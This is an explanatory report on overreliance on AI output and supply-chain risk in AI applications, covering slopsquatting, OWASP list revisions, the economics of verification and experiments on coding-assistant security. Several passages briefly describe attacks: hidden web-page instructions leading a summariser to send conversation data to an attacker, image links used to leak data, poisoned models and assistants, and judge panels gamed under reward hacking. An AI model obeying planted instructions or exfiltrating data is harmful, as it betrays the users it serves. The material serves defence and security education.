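# Overreliance on AI output and supply-chain risk from model APIs and third-party components

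## What is trusted without a check, and how that becomes a security exposure

Overreliance on AI output means accepting wrong output from a model because nobody checked it or the check was too weak. Supply-chain risk comes from everything an AI application takes from other people: the model, the service that runs it, and the software packages, datasets and plugins around it. Security guidance usually lists the two separately, but in ordinary work they often occur together, most plainly when a programmer asks a model for help.

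### From an answer to running code

Suppose a developer needs to read an unfamiliar file format and asks for help from a coding assistant, a program built on a large language model (LLM). The assistant replies with some Python and a command that installs the package the code needs. The developer pastes the command into a terminal. An installer looks up the package's name in a public registry (PyPI, for Python), downloads the file that someone uploaded under that name, and unpacks it. Some packages run a script during installation, and others run only when the developer's program loads them. Either way, the code runs with the developer's permissions, so it can read anything the developer can, including source code, saved passwords and the keys to company servers, and send it over the network.

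Nobody had to break in. At each of these points a person or a program accepted something without a check:

1. The developer assumed that the answer came from the model whose name is on the product.
2. The developer took the model's word that a package of this name exists and does the job.
3. The developer accepted the publisher, a stranger who may have registered the name last week.
4. The installer fetched the file, along with any further packages that the file lists as requirements, and nobody read the code in any of them.
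5. The operating system ran the code as if the developer had written it.

Almost the same case appears in OWASP's *LLM09*, the 2023 entry on overreliance in a list of LLM risks. OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, is a non-profit foundation whose ranked lists many security teams use as a starting point. In its scenario, a model suggests a library that does not exist, and a developer who trusts the suggestion builds a malicious package into a firm's software. OWASP's *LLM09:2025 Misinformation* explains how this can happen. Attackers query popular coding assistants, note which invented package names come up often, and publish malicious packages under those names, which is called slopsquatting. A real package with a careless or hostile maintainer can do the same damage if nobody checks it.

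### Overreliance and justified reliance

The 2023 entry ties overreliance to erroneous information that people or systems trust "without oversight or confirmation". Overreliance in this sense requires both a wrong output and a check that was missing or too weak to catch it. A developer who installs an unchecked package that turns out to be fine has not overrelied on the output, but was still exposed, and exposure is what matters for security. Skipping a check lets through the occasional accidental error, but an attacker who knows that people skip it can deliberately introduce an error that it would have caught.

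In one scenario in OWASP's 2025 text, a medical chatbot gives poor advice and its owner is sued, with no attacker involved. This is also overreliance, and the harm is serious. Unlike in the package case, though, nobody profits from the missing check or looks for other places where one is missing.

Reliance is justified when someone has done a check that fits the stakes, or when an error would do little harm and be easy to see. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre, a government body, draws roughly this line in its advice to organisations. It treats drafting generic text and summarising public, non-sensitive material (with checks) as safer, and decisions, security settings, code deployment, and legal or personnel matters as riskier. It also warns that people may assume "the AI checked it" when no check took place. A developer who asks an assistant to rename variables and then runs a good test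 suite relies on the model heavily, but with good reason. If the same developer pastes an install command from the assistant, the tests give much less assurance, because they exercise the features the program uses and may never run a few lines that steal passwords.

Verification means checking an output or component against something other than the source that produced it. Not all common advice meets that standard. The first preventive measure in OWASP's 2023 entry includes comparing several of a model's responses to one prompt and filtering out the inconsistent ones, while the second is to cross-check the output with trusted external sources. Comparing responses will catch errors that vary between attempts, but not an invented package name that the model repeats every time. According to OWASP, attackers look for names that recur, so this comparison would be weakest against the names most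 likely to be used in slopsquatting.

OWASP (2023), in version 1.1 of its list, distinguished overreliance from "insecure output handling", which means failing to validate and clean a model's output before passing it to another program. For example, an application handles output insecurely if it lets the browser run a hidden script in a chatbot's reply. But an install command that names a malicious package can be well formed, so a filter for dangerous characters will let it through even though the package is the wrong one to install.

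### The parts of an AI application's supply chain

An AI application's supply chain is everything it depends on that others make or run. Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Lifting the Veil on Composition, Risks, and Mitigations*, define it more broadly, as the ecosystem and sequence of processes for developing, training, deploying and distributing applications that use large language models. They sort its components into artifacts (data, models, prompts and code), platforms that host or serve them, toolchains for building and deploying models, and the finished applications. Six parts matter most to someone who builds or uses an application. The failures in the table come from OWASP's 2023 attack scenarios, except for the relay's.

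| Part | What it is | One way it can fail the user |
|---|---|---|
| Official provider | The company that develops a model and sells direct access to it, usually through an API (an interface to which other programs send requests) | It changes its terms, so that customers' data goes into training unless they opt out |
| Relay | A third-party service between the user and the official provider; studies also say router, gateway or shadow API | It answers with a different model from the one the customer named and paid for |
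| Model file | A trained model that users download and run themselves | An attacker poisons a public model for economic analysis so that it generates fake news |
| Package | Reusable code that an installer fetches from a registry | An attacker tricks model developers into downloading a compromised package and takes their data |
| Dataset | Text or examples for training a model, adapting it, or giving it documents to look things up in | An attacker poisons public data so that the trained model subtly favours certain companies |
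| Plugin | Any third-party add-on that gives a model or agent new abilities, including instruction files ("skills") and tool servers | A flight-search plugin produces fake links that lead users to a scam |

Users mostly get model files, packages and plugins from hubs, which are public sites where anyone can download them. Most hubs also let almost anyone upload. Hugging Face is the best-known hub for models, and PyPI is the equivalent for Python packages. The official provider and the relay deliver only answers, so the customer never holds the model that produced them. A downloaded file stays on disk and can be inspected later, but a hosted model can change between requests, and the customer sees only the text it returns.

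Few users choose all of these parts, because packages pull in other packages, and a model file may descend from an older model that someone else adapted. Huang and colleagues surveyed research from 2018 to 2024 and found 218 papers on the risks of artifacts, but only 11 on those of platforms and 8 on those of toolchains. These counts don't measure how dangerous each area is.

### How a claim and a component meet

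Overreliance means accepting a model's claims without checking them, and it becomes a supply-chain risk when the model recommends a third-party component. If a developer installs a package because an assistant recommended it, they put a stranger's code on their machine. The same risk arises when an assistant suggests a model to download, a dataset to train on or a plugin to enable. A developer who would never run a file from an unknown sender may run one without hesitation when an otherwise helpful answer recommends it.

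A bad component can also lead to a bad claim. In OWASP's scenario of the poisoned economic model, the victim first accepts a model file and later believes what the model writes. The 2026 edition of the OWASP list presents attacks as moving in this direction. DCOD's *OWASP Top 10 LLM 2026* (2026) describes the ten risks as three concentric rings. The outer ring contains supply chain and the other points of entry, the middle ring contains risks that pass an attack on or amplify it, such as giving an agent too much autonomy, and the centre contains the final harms, including misinformation. This arrangement fits the poisoned model well but fits the opening example less well, because there the false statement came first and let the bad component in.

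Overreliance and supply-chain risk make each other worse, so a control that covers only one still leaves a firm exposed. A firm can require careful review of everything its assistant writes and still run that assistant through a relay that nobody has examined. It can also vet its suppliers thoroughly and then let its developers install whatever the vetted model suggests.

### Identity, alteration and safety

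People often confuse three questions about a component or an answer: whether it is what it is presented as, whether anyone has altered it, and whether it is safe or, for an answer, correct. A good result on one is little evidence about the others.

A component's identity, its integrity, and the safety or correctness of what it delivers are separate properties. A slopsquatted package comes from the account that registered its name, and the developer's copy matches the registry's byte for byte, but the package is malware. A relay that secretly sends requests to a cheaper model may return the right answer, though not from the model the customer chose. If an attacker tampers with a copy of a public model and passes it off as the original, most of its answers may be as good as before. An official provider's own unaltered model can also confidently state something false.

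Three technical tools come up constantly in this field, and they bear almost entirely on identity and alteration.

A *digest* is a short fingerprint computed from a file, and it changes if the file changes at all. Comparing digests shows whether two copies are the same, but it won't reveal tampering if an attacker supplied both the file and the digest.

The holder of a secret key computes a *signature* from a file, and anyone can check it with the matching public key. A valid signature shows that the keyholder signed this exact file, but not who the keyholder is or whether the file is harmless.

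*Provenance* is a verifiable record of who made a component, from what and by which process. It lets a user trace a package back to its source code and build, but a package deliberately written as malware can also have a complete and truthful record.

In its 2023 list, OWASP recommended signing models and code from external suppliers and using a signed bill of materials, a machine-readable list of the components in a product. It added that these bills did not cover models or datasets at the time. Signatures and bills of materials help a user establish what a component is and where it came from. Checking whether code is safe to run or a sentence is true requires other methods, such as reading, testing, scanning, or asking someone who knows the subject. Better supply-chain tools therefore reduce the opportunities for substitution and tampering, but they do very little about a wrong answer from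 a genuine model.

### How the OWASP categories changed

OWASP has revised its list several times since 2023, and these revisions show that security practitioners have changed what they blame for unchecked output.

| Edition | Unchecked or false output | Supply chain |
|---|---|---|
| First draft, 2023 | Overreliance on LLM-generated content, 6th | No entry |
| Version 0.5, July 2023 | Overreliance, 9th | 5th |
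| Version 1.1, October 2023 | Overreliance, 9th | 5th |
| 2025 edition | Misinformation, 9th | 3rd |
| 2026 edition | Misinformation, 7th | 4th |

OWASP's Top 10 for LLM applications included overreliance before it included supply-chain risk. ReversingLabs' *OWASP readies Top 10 for LLM app sec risk* reproduces the first draft and quotes Chris Hughes, then security chief at Aquia, who said overreliance "isn't necessarily a direct technical vulnerability" but considered it among the most pertinent risks in the draft. OWASP (2023) added supply-chain risk in its draft dated 1 July, reasoning that AI developers reuse pre-trained models and crowdsourced data as well as code.

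The 2025 edition, whose cover is dated 18 November 2024 according to Eric (2026) in *OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications 全覽*, no longer has an entry titled Overreliance. Tenable's *What You Must Know About the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications* describes the change as an update of the old guidance that now focuses on hallucinations, the plausible falsehoods that models generate. The 2023 edition defined the problem as the trust that people or systems place in an output, but the 2025 edition treats the output itself as the problem and overreliance as a "related issue" that makes the damage worse. The 2025 definition also mentions only users who trust too much and leaves out systems. Reviewing and cross-checking outputs came first in the 2023 list of measures but third in 2025, after two techniques for improving the model's answers. OWASP does not call either list a ranking, so the order may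 mean little, but a reader who worked down the newer one would try to improve the model before checking its outputs.

The third edition appeared in August 2026 (OWASP's download page is dated 3 August; OWASP, 2026), and its misinformation entry again covers programs that rely on model output, as well as people. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* describes the entry as covering false, incomplete or unsupported output that seems credible enough to influence "a human decision, automated workflow or an agent action". Invicti's *OWASP LLM Top 10 2026* (2026), a security vendor's commentary, gives an example that the 2025 wording missed. A developer assistant that reports problems in a codebase invents a vulnerability and files it as critical, and an engineer spends three hours looking for it. The assistant's output had already triggered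 an action in another system before anyone read it.

Help Net Security's *OWASP 2026 LLM Top 10* (2026) reports that practitioners' votes carried 75 per cent of the weight in the ranking and the incident record carried the rest, so neither rank measures how often things go wrong. Misinformation rose two places only because the incident record put it far higher than the voters did. Supply chain fell from third to fourth as excessive agency, the risk of giving an AI system more power to act than it needs, rose from sixth to third. The fall does not mean that OWASP considers the supply chain safer. The category now explicitly includes third-party models, training data, adapters (small files that modify a model) and other model artifacts, according to SC Media, which produced its summary in partnership with OWASP.

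The advice has also shifted towards limiting the damage a mistake can do. In the September 2026 announcement (OWASP, 2026), the list's founder, Steve Wilson, argues for assuming that AI will sometimes fail or be fooled, and for enforceable controls on what it can access, decide and do. The developer in the opening example could apply this by trying the new package in an isolated environment that contains no passwords. The 2026 list covers models as components inside an application. For models that can act through tools, OWASP refers readers to a separate Top 10 for Agentic Applications, first published in December 2025. An assistant that runs the install command itself falls under that second list, and it can run a package's code before any developer has seen the package's name.

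## Theory: when checking is worth its cost, and why people and programs skip it

Checking takes time, so nobody checks every answer a model gives or every component it recommends. Whether a particular check is worth making depends on four quantities:

- *p*, the chance that the output is harmful
- *d*, the chance that the check catches the harm if it is there
- *L*, the loss if the harm gets through
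- *c*, the cost of the check

On average the check prevents a loss of *p* × *d* × *L*, so it pays when *p* × *d* × *L* > *c*.

Suppose an assistant recommends an unfamiliar package, and take these invented figures. Checking the package's publisher, age and source code uses a few minutes of a developer's time, worth $5. Malware would cost the firm $50,000, and the check would expose a malicious package four times in five. Checking then pays once *p* exceeds 5 / (0.8 × 50,000), or 1 in 8,000. At that rate, a developer who installs one such package every working day would meet a malicious one about every 32 years. The check is worth making each time, yet a developer who made it for 40 years would find only one malicious package on average, and more than a third would find none. A firm that would go bankrupt after losing $50,000 has reason to check at even lower values of *p*.

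The value of *d* depends on the harm as well as the check. O'Brien, Milewicz and Eisty (2026), in *How Researchers Use and Verify AI Coding Assistants*, analysed 527 researchers' accounts of a task they had done with an AI tool. Of these researchers, 52.8 per cent described running the generated code, 3 per cent mentioned automated tests and 2 per cent mentioned a review by someone else. Running code is better for finding crashes than subtly wrong statistics, and if the code includes a malicious package, running it causes the harm the check was meant to prevent. The researchers' confidence in their evaluation had no reliable link to the methods they reported, but was linked to their confidence in the tool and in themselves. This suggests that people may be poor judges of their own *d*, although the accounts were recollections and some respondents may have checked more than they wrote down.

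The cost of a check includes its false alarms. Suppose that 10 items in 10,000 are bad, and a check catches 80 per cent of them but also flags 5 per cent of the good ones. Someone must then look through about 500 false alarms to find eight real problems. At $5 a look, this costs about $2,500, which is a low price for stopping eight malicious packages but more than the $800 of harm that eight bad citations would do at $100 each. *HALLMARK* (2026), a benchmark for citation-checking tools, similarly concludes that LLM checkers are worth using where bad entries are common, or where a person later filters out the false alarms.

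### Why people skip checks that would pay

The person who does the check often bears little of the loss. If the developer in the example would bear 1 per cent of the firm's $50,000 loss, checking is worthwhile for them only when *p* exceeds 1 in 80. When *p* is between 1 in 8,000 and 1 in 80, checking is worthwhile for the firm, but a developer who considers only their own interest will skip it.

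When errors are rare, people also wrongly learn that checking is unnecessary. Someone who skips the check a thousand times will probably see nothing go wrong, and if malware does get in, it may stay quiet enough that nobody traces it to the install command. A low count of incidents doesn't prove that *p* is low either, because the count also depends on existing defences. According to Invicti, OWASP's 2026 list makes this argument about prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material a model reads. Practitioners voted it the top risk, but the incident record alone would have dropped it from the top ten. The list attributes the gap to a "defense effect", meaning that security teams work so hard against this attack that few successes reach public databases. This explanation is plausible, but a low count could also mean that the danger is small.

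Most people don't know *p*, so they judge by how the answer looks. One participant in *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations* (2025), a qualitative study, was more likely to verify an answer when an error would matter more, when they knew less about the subject and when the answer seemed more illogical, a rule close to the sum above. Others checked only when an answer seemed wrong, unclear or strange. In the survey in *When Should I Trust This?* (2026), 38.9 per cent of respondents said that high-stakes subjects prompted them to double-check. But an answer's appearance is a poor guide to its accuracy. When a person writes a clear explanation with the right technical terms, the effort involved is some evidence that they know the subject. A model writes just as fluently when it is wrong, so its text looks as if someone has already checked it.

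Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefits, perhaps unconsciously. Overreliance would then be a strategic choice that depends on how much effort checking takes, rather than an inevitable bias. They tested this in five studies with 731 online participants, who had to pick the true exit of a maze from four candidates. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was normally right 80 per cent of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route highlighted on the maze, which went through a wall when the suggestion was wrong.

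When people saw only the suggestion, they accepted more wrong answers in medium-sized mazes than in small ones. Highlighting the route made no difference in either, but it reduced overreliance in the largest mazes, where following a line takes much less work than finding the way out. Easier explanations and higher pay for correct answers also reduced overreliance. These results fit the cost-benefit account well. However, the suggestion was wrong in about one maze in five, and anyone who traced the line could see it cross a wall. Malicious packages are much rarer and better hidden. If the account applies to them too, showing a package's age and publisher beside the install command should help more than telling developers to be careful, because it makes checking easier.

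Research on automation puts more weight on attention. Automation bias is the tendency to rely on an automated aid's advice, or its silence, instead of checking for oneself. For example, a developer may install whatever the assistant recommends, or assume that code is safe because a scanner raised no alert. *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviewed experiments on automated and decision-support systems and found that complacency arises when people have several tasks at once and manual tasks compete with the automated task for their attention.

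The two accounts overlap because the effort of checking includes attention, but they imply different remedies. If people choose to skip a check, higher stakes or rewards should change their minds. If they are too busy to even consider checking, higher stakes may do little, and the remedy is to give them less to do or make the check automatic. The maze experiments don't show which explanation is right, because participants had no other task to attend to.

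### How an attacker changes the sum

An accidental error does harm only if it happens to lead to something bad. If a model invents a package name that nobody has registered, the installer can't find the package and the developer loses a minute. Once an attacker registers that name with a malicious package, which is called slopsquatting, a developer who follows the same answer installs malware. The model makes the mistake as often as before, but *p* has risen from almost nothing to the chance that the model suggests that name.

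Attackers can only prepare for errors they can predict, so it matters that some invented names recur. Where attackers have registered such names, the average error rate understates *p*. Suppose that 1 per cent of a firm's requests for a package concern an obscure file format, and that the assistant answers one in 200 of these with a name an attacker has registered. If all its other recommendations are harmless, the average error rate is 1 in 20,000, below the threshold of 1 in 8,000, and the firm might decide that checking isn't worth it. But for requests about the obscure format, a $5 check prevents an average loss of $200.

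Attackers can change the other terms too. Looking up a package name in the registry catches any invented name that nobody has registered, but once an attacker registers the name, the look-up finds a package and *d* falls to zero. A convincing description and a few earlier versions also make a closer inspection less likely to catch the package. Attackers also raise *L* by choosing what the code steals.

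The trade-off favours attackers over defenders. An attacker registers a package name once, with little effort, and every developer who receives the same answer from the model is a possible victim, so the attack can be worthwhile even if it is unlikely to succeed against any one developer. Defenders have to spend effort on every check. A developer who finds and reports a malicious package also protects people who never checked, but gets nothing for protecting them, so developers who consider only their own losses will check less than would be best for everyone.

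### When a program acts on the answer

A harmful command in a chat window does nothing until someone copies and runs it, but a program that passes the model's reply straight to a command line runs it immediately. The 2026 OWASP list, as Invicti quotes it, warns that once people or other systems act on what a model writes, "a wrong answer turns into a wrong action". Automation removes the user's pause before acting, which was a weak check but caught some errors.

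OWASP's *LLM05:2025 Improper Output Handling* adds that prompts can control what a model writes, so a program that does what the output says gives anyone who can influence the prompt indirect access to its functions. That person need not be the user. In one of OWASP's scenarios, a tool that summarises websites reads a page with hidden instructions, collects sensitive content from the user's conversation and sends it to an attacker's server.

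The remedy is to check the text immediately before another program acts on it, using rules that suit that program. A general filter applied earlier cannot do this well, because the danger depends on where the text goes. For example, the apostrophe in "O'Neill" is harmless in a letter, but in a carelessly built database query it can end the name early and turn the rest of the text into commands.

| Where the text goes | What can go wrong | Validation at that point |
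|---|---|---|
| Command line (shell) | The text runs as a command | Never run it directly; let the model choose only from a fixed set of commands |
| Database | A query alters or deletes records | Fix the query's structure in advance and insert the model's text only as data |
| Browser | A hidden script runs on the reader's page | Encode the text so that the browser displays code instead of running it |
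| File path | The path leads outside the intended folder | Work out the full path and refuse anything outside the folder |
| Tool call | The tool does something the user never asked for | Compare the request with what this user may do, and ask a person before anything irreversible |

Invicti reports that the 2026 edition also covers programs that act on a reply just by displaying it. Some chat clients automatically fetch images and other outside resources that a reply mentions. If an attacker gets the model to write private data into an image's web address, the client sends that data to the attacker's server when it requests the image, without the user clicking anything.

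Automated checks are cheap enough to run every time. If each harmful output causes a $50,000 loss, a check that costs a tenth of a cent and catches 80 per cent of them pays for itself when more than one output in 40 million is harmful. Programs skip such checks for a simpler reason than people do, which is that nobody wrote them, and the omission then applies to every output the program handles.

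Validation does not stop a harmful instruction that is well formed, such as the install command for a malicious package. Fixing a query's structure in advance works when the model supplies only a name or a date. In another of OWASP's scenarios, the model writes the whole query, and a user asks it to delete every table in the database. The query is valid, so the protection has to come from permissions, for example a database account that can read records but not delete them. The Isle of Man Cyber Security Centre recommends limiting privileges so that a failure in output handling does less damage. In the sum, validation raises *d* and limited privileges lower *L*.

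### Why a second model is a weaker check than it seems

Many systems have a second model review the first one's output. Suppose that 2 per cent of outputs are bad and two successive checks each catch 80 per cent of them. If the checks fail independently, 4 per cent of the bad outputs get past both, which is 0.08 per cent of all outputs. If the checks miss exactly the same bad outputs, 0.4 per cent of all outputs are bad and get past both, as many as with one check.

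Let *r* be the correlation between the two checks' misses, from 0 for independent checks to 1 for checks with identical blind spots. Most real pairs probably fall somewhere between. The second check then catches 0.8 × (1 − *r*) of the bad outputs that got past the first. At *r* = 0.5 it catches 40 per cent of them, and 0.24 per cent of all outputs are bad and pass both checks. Someone deciding whether to add a second check should use this lower catch rate as *d*, not the 80 per cent that the check catches alone.

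Models tend to make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) measured how often two models agree when both answer a multiple-choice question wrongly, and found substantially more agreement between accurate models and between those with the same developer or base architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that errors become more similar as models become more capable, and that question difficulty explained little of the trend. A better reviewing model may therefore catch more errors on its own but still add less than its accuracy suggests when it checks another good model's work.

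Using models from different companies may not solve the problem. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models acting as judges were about as correlated across providers as within one. This seems to conflict with the earlier finding about developers, but the models in that study were answering questions, not judging answers. In up to 28 per cent of the later study's comparisons, a test that treated the judges' votes as independent found one system better than another by a statistically significant margin, while a test that allowed for the correlation did not.

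Adding more models doesn't necessarily help either. If 15 models were each right 70 per cent of the time and erred independently, a majority vote would be right about 95 per cent of the time. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) tested a vote of 15 models on legal questions, and the majority was right 84.3 per cent of the time, against 90.5 per cent for the best single model. At least one model had the right answer to 98.4 per cent of the questions, but the vote often didn't select it. Models that got a question wrong chose the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. That figure describes which wrong answer the models chose, not how often they failed together, so it is not the *r* in the formula. None of these studies measured how often two models miss the same malicious package.

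Panels can still be useful. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) cites work in which a panel of smaller models from different families beat a single large judge on several benchmarks. It also warns that all the members may respond to the same misleading feature, which shifts the panel's score without causing disagreement. A firm that sends outputs to a person only when its models disagree would miss this, and an attacker who found the feature could exploit it repeatedly.

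A second check adds more if it uses different information from the first, such as a package's publication history or its behaviour in an isolated environment. It doesn't always need a model. In *HALLMARK*, giving models extra tools multiplied the estimated cost per citation by 2.2 to 4.4 and raised both false alarms and the share of bad citations caught. The rule-based program bibtex-updater achieved a comparable balance without an LLM. A human reviewer can also bring different information, but they bring less of it if they read the model's verdict first, because automation bias makes them more likely to miss what the model missed.

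## Experiments with people who write code with an assistant

Researchers test whether coding assistants make software less secure by giving the same programming tasks to people with and without an assistant, then looking for flaws in their code. These experiments include the developer, unlike tests of a model alone, and the developer can reject a bad suggestion, repair it or add their own mistakes.

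An assistant could make people's code worse, and it could also make them worse at judging that code. These effects need separate evidence. A developer who knows their code is weak can fix it or ask a colleague to review it before release, but one who wrongly believes it is secure will probably do neither.

### Two early experiments

In *Do Users Write More Insecure Code with AI Assistants?* (2022), Perry, Srivastava and colleagues gave 33 people an assistant built on Codex, an early code-writing model from OpenAI, and had 14 others work without one. Two-thirds of the 47 were undergraduates and 15 per cent were professionals. Everyone could search the web, had up to two hours, and knew the problems were security-related. Two raters graded the answers to five tasks.

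| Task | What a secure answer had to get right | Secure with the assistant | Secure without it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encrypt and decrypt text (Python) | A sound cipher, and a tag that reveals tampering | 21% | 43% |
| Sign a message (Python) | A library with a good source of randomness | 3% | 21% |
| Open files from one folder only (Python) | Paths and links that lead out of the folder | 12% | 29% |
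| Add a record to a database (JavaScript) | Keeping the user's text apart from the command | 36% | 50% |
| Write a number with commas (C) | Memory limits and very large numbers | 21% | 14% |

These percentages look more precise than they are, because each person in the group of 14 counts for seven percentage points. In the database task, 12 of the 33 assisted participants wrote code that allowed SQL injection, in which text typed by a user becomes part of a database command, compared with 1 of the 14 unassisted participants (p = 0.041, meaning that a gap this large would arise about 4 per cent of the time if the assistant made no difference). When Perry and colleagues pooled the five tasks and adjusted for participants' backgrounds, the assistant roughly halved the odds of a secure answer, but p was 0.056, just above the usual 0.05 cut-off. Their headline claim of "significantly less secure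 code" therefore rests on comparisons within single tasks.

The signing task comes closest to a supply-chain decision, because participants had to choose a library. The assistant often used libraries whose documentation warns that they are insecure. One participant received code that needed such a library, used the error messages to work out which one to import, wrote some tests, and submitted the code once it passed. The tests showed only that the code could sign a message, not that it did so safely. Another participant trusted the assistant because "it used library functions".

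*Lost at C* (Sandoval, Pearce and colleagues, 2022) had a more reassuring result. The researchers asked 58 students to write 11 functions for a shopping list in C, a language in which programmers manage memory by hand and easily make dangerous mistakes. Half the students had an assistant that suggested the next few lines as they typed. The students had two weeks and worked on their own computers. Three researchers read the submissions without knowing which group each came from and marked the security bugs, which took 66 person-hours.

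The assisted students had fewer severe bugs per line of code, by up to 22 per cent on one measure. Sandoval and colleagues also set 10 per cent as the largest increase in the bug rate they would tolerate. For functions that compiled, they could rule out a larger increase with assistance (p = 0.04).

However, the assisted students completed more functions, and those that compiled contained 451 severe bugs in total, compared with 290 in the other group. The rate per function was also slightly higher, at 2.21 compared with 2.09. Even if an assistant doesn't change the error rate, helping people write more code increases the number of flaws that someone has to find.

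The students' own lines were about as faulty as the model's. In the assisted group, students wrote 60 per cent of the code themselves, and that share contained 63 per cent of the bugs. But the assistant also repeated students' mistakes. A common mistake was to store an item's name in a way that could leave the program using memory it had already released. When a student made this mistake first, the assistant usually suggested it again elsewhere.

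### Why the results differed

Most of Perry and colleagues' tasks depended on knowing which cipher to use or which library is safe, for example, and one wrong choice could make the whole answer insecure. Participants without the assistant had to look for the right choice, and some found it by searching the web, which assisted participants may have been less likely to do. The students writing the shopping list had to take care with every pointer. Both groups of students averaged about two severe bugs per function, so the assistant had less room to make things worse. The assistant also had no clear effect on security in the C task in the first experiment.

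The two teams also measured different things. Perry and colleagues graded whole answers written in a two-hour session and looked for a difference between the groups. Sandoval and colleagues counted bugs per line after two weeks of work and looked for evidence against a large increase. The results are compatible because an assistant could lead people to a bad cryptographic library without affecting how carefully they handle memory.

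### No AI, free Gemini and paid Gemini

Jost, Horstmann and colleagues (2026), in *The Impact of AI-Assisted Development on Software Security*, ran a larger experiment with 159 developers recruited through the freelancing site Upwork. They were split into three groups of 53: one worked without AI, one with the free version of Google's Gemini, and one with the paid version. The developers had two days to write parts of a Python web application that lets users register, log in and keep a list of links, and were all instructed to pay attention to security. Two researchers gave each program a point for each of five weaknesses it avoided.

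Among the 138 programs that worked, the average score was 1.81 out of 5 without AI, 2.07 with free Gemini and 2.26 with paid Gemini. After adjusting for experience, workload and other factors, Jost and colleagues found no statistically significant difference between the groups (p = 0.077). The experiment provides no evidence that Gemini made code less secure overall, and weak evidence that it helped.

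The results for individual weaknesses vary much more than the totals.

| Weakness | No AI | Free Gemini | Paid Gemini |
|---|---|---|---|
| Insecure password storage | 40% | 17% | 20% |
| SQL injection | 21% | 7% | 14% |
| Cross-site scripting (a page runs code that a user typed in) | 79% | 85% | 66% |
| Poor checking of users' input | 83% | 90% | 78% |
| Cross-site request forgery (another website can act in a logged-in user's name) | 96% | 93% | 96% |

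Gemini seems to have helped most with dangers developers already knew about. Nineteen participants reported taking steps against SQL injection, but only four did so for request forgery, which nearly every program allowed. Some participants said that Gemini left out security measures until they asked for them. One received login code that stored passwords as plain text, but he knew enough about password storage to notice.

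Jost and colleagues conclude that programming experience improves security and that Gemini cannot fully replace it, but their evidence for the second claim is thin. In their table of estimates, an extra standard deviation of experience, about five years, raised the odds of avoiding a weakness by 23 per cent (their text also gives 43 per cent). Paid Gemini raised the odds by a larger 54 per cent in the same table, but this effect was no longer significant once they corrected for comparing three groups (p = 0.065). Their statistical model also has no term for the combination of experience and AI, so it cannot show whether Gemini helped beginners more than experts.

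Security experience did not help measurably. Developers who reported security experience averaged 1.95 points and those who reported none averaged 2.20, a gap that could easily be chance. But the category was broad enough to include anyone who had taken a security course.

### No secure code with or without Copilot

Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, studied the narrower job of calling security interfaces, the ready-made functions that handle things like encryption and login. They hired 44 professional Java developers, who each did one task with GitHub Copilot, an assistant built into the code editor, and another without it. They varied the order and which task came with Copilot, so that 22 people did each task in each condition. One task was to open an encrypted connection to a server. The other was to get a user's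 permission, through Google's login system, to count the unread messages in a Gmail inbox. All 44 knew that the researchers would judge security as well as function.

Developers worked much faster with Copilot, and more of them finished the Gmail task. Everyone completed the connection task, taking an average of 14 minutes with Copilot and 26 without it. In the Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers produced a working program with Copilot, compared with 10 of 22 without it, and the average time fell from 62 minutes to 23.

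None of the programs was fully secure. In the connection task, 18 of the 22 developers with Copilot and 19 of the 22 without it chose an outdated version of the encryption protocol or failed to rule one out. None of the 44 programs checked that the server's certificate matched the intended server, so an attacker with a certificate for a different server could pose as the intended one. In the Gmail task, every program the researchers reviewed lacked the standard protections against forged login requests and stolen login codes.

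If everyone fails a standard as demanding as "fully secure", it can't show a difference between the groups. Counts of individual mistakes could have shown one, but Mousavi and colleagues found no significant effect there either. As with the shopping list in C, unaided developers did so badly that the assistant had little room to make things worse.

Of these four experiments, only the one by Perry and colleagues suggests that an assistant makes code less secure, and it had the smallest control group. Jost and colleagues also describe an earlier study by Asare and colleagues of 25 students and professionals. Participants wrote more secure code with Copilot on the harder of two problems and did about equally well with and without it on the easier one. *Factors Influencing the Quality of AI-Generated Code* (Gəruslu, Aliyeva and Tüzün, 2026), a review of 24 studies, also reports both improvements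 and risks. The evidence does not support a general claim that people write less secure code with an assistant, but it does show that an assistant does not solve the problem of insecure code.

These findings all concern assistants that nobody has tampered with. Jost and colleagues mention a laboratory experiment by Oh and colleagues with 30 professional developers, in which those who used a poisoned assistant were more likely to write insecure code. The finding that ordinary assistants do no harm on average is therefore little reassurance about compromised ones.

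### Whether people can tell

People's judgement of their own code was poor in every experiment that measured it. After each task, Mousavi and colleagues asked the developers whether they had solved it securely. Between 63 and 77 per cent agreed, depending on the task and on whether they had used Copilot. Only 11 of the 88 ratings expressed disagreement, although all the code the researchers reviewed was insecure. In the Gemini experiment, developers rated the security of their programs at between 5.2 and 5.5 on average on a seven-point scale, while the typical program had three of the five weaknesses. The two scales are not directly comparable, but those ratings seem too high for programs that store passwords badly or let other websites act for their users.

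People without an assistant also judged badly, so poor judgement alone doesn't show overreliance. The evidence that an assistant makes people's judgement worse comes mainly from Perry and colleagues. On every task, assisted participants were on average more confident in the security of their answers than unassisted ones, though the assisted answers were often less secure. Among people whose encryption code was insecure, the average confidence rating was 3.5 with the assistant and 2.0 without it.

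The newer experiments found smaller effects or none. Self-rated security was 5.23 without AI, 5.41 with free Gemini and 5.48 with paid Gemini, and the code also got slightly better in that order. In the Copilot experiment, developers admitted that their code was insecure in 8 of 44 ratings without Copilot and 3 of 44 with it. The difference is in the same direction as in the first experiment, but Mousavi and colleagues found no statistically significant effect. Sandoval and colleagues used their exit questionnaire to collect background information, so their study provides no evidence about confidence.

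The evidence that people can't tell whether their code is secure is therefore stronger than the evidence that assistants make code worse. Whether assistants also add to people's overconfidence is still uncertain.

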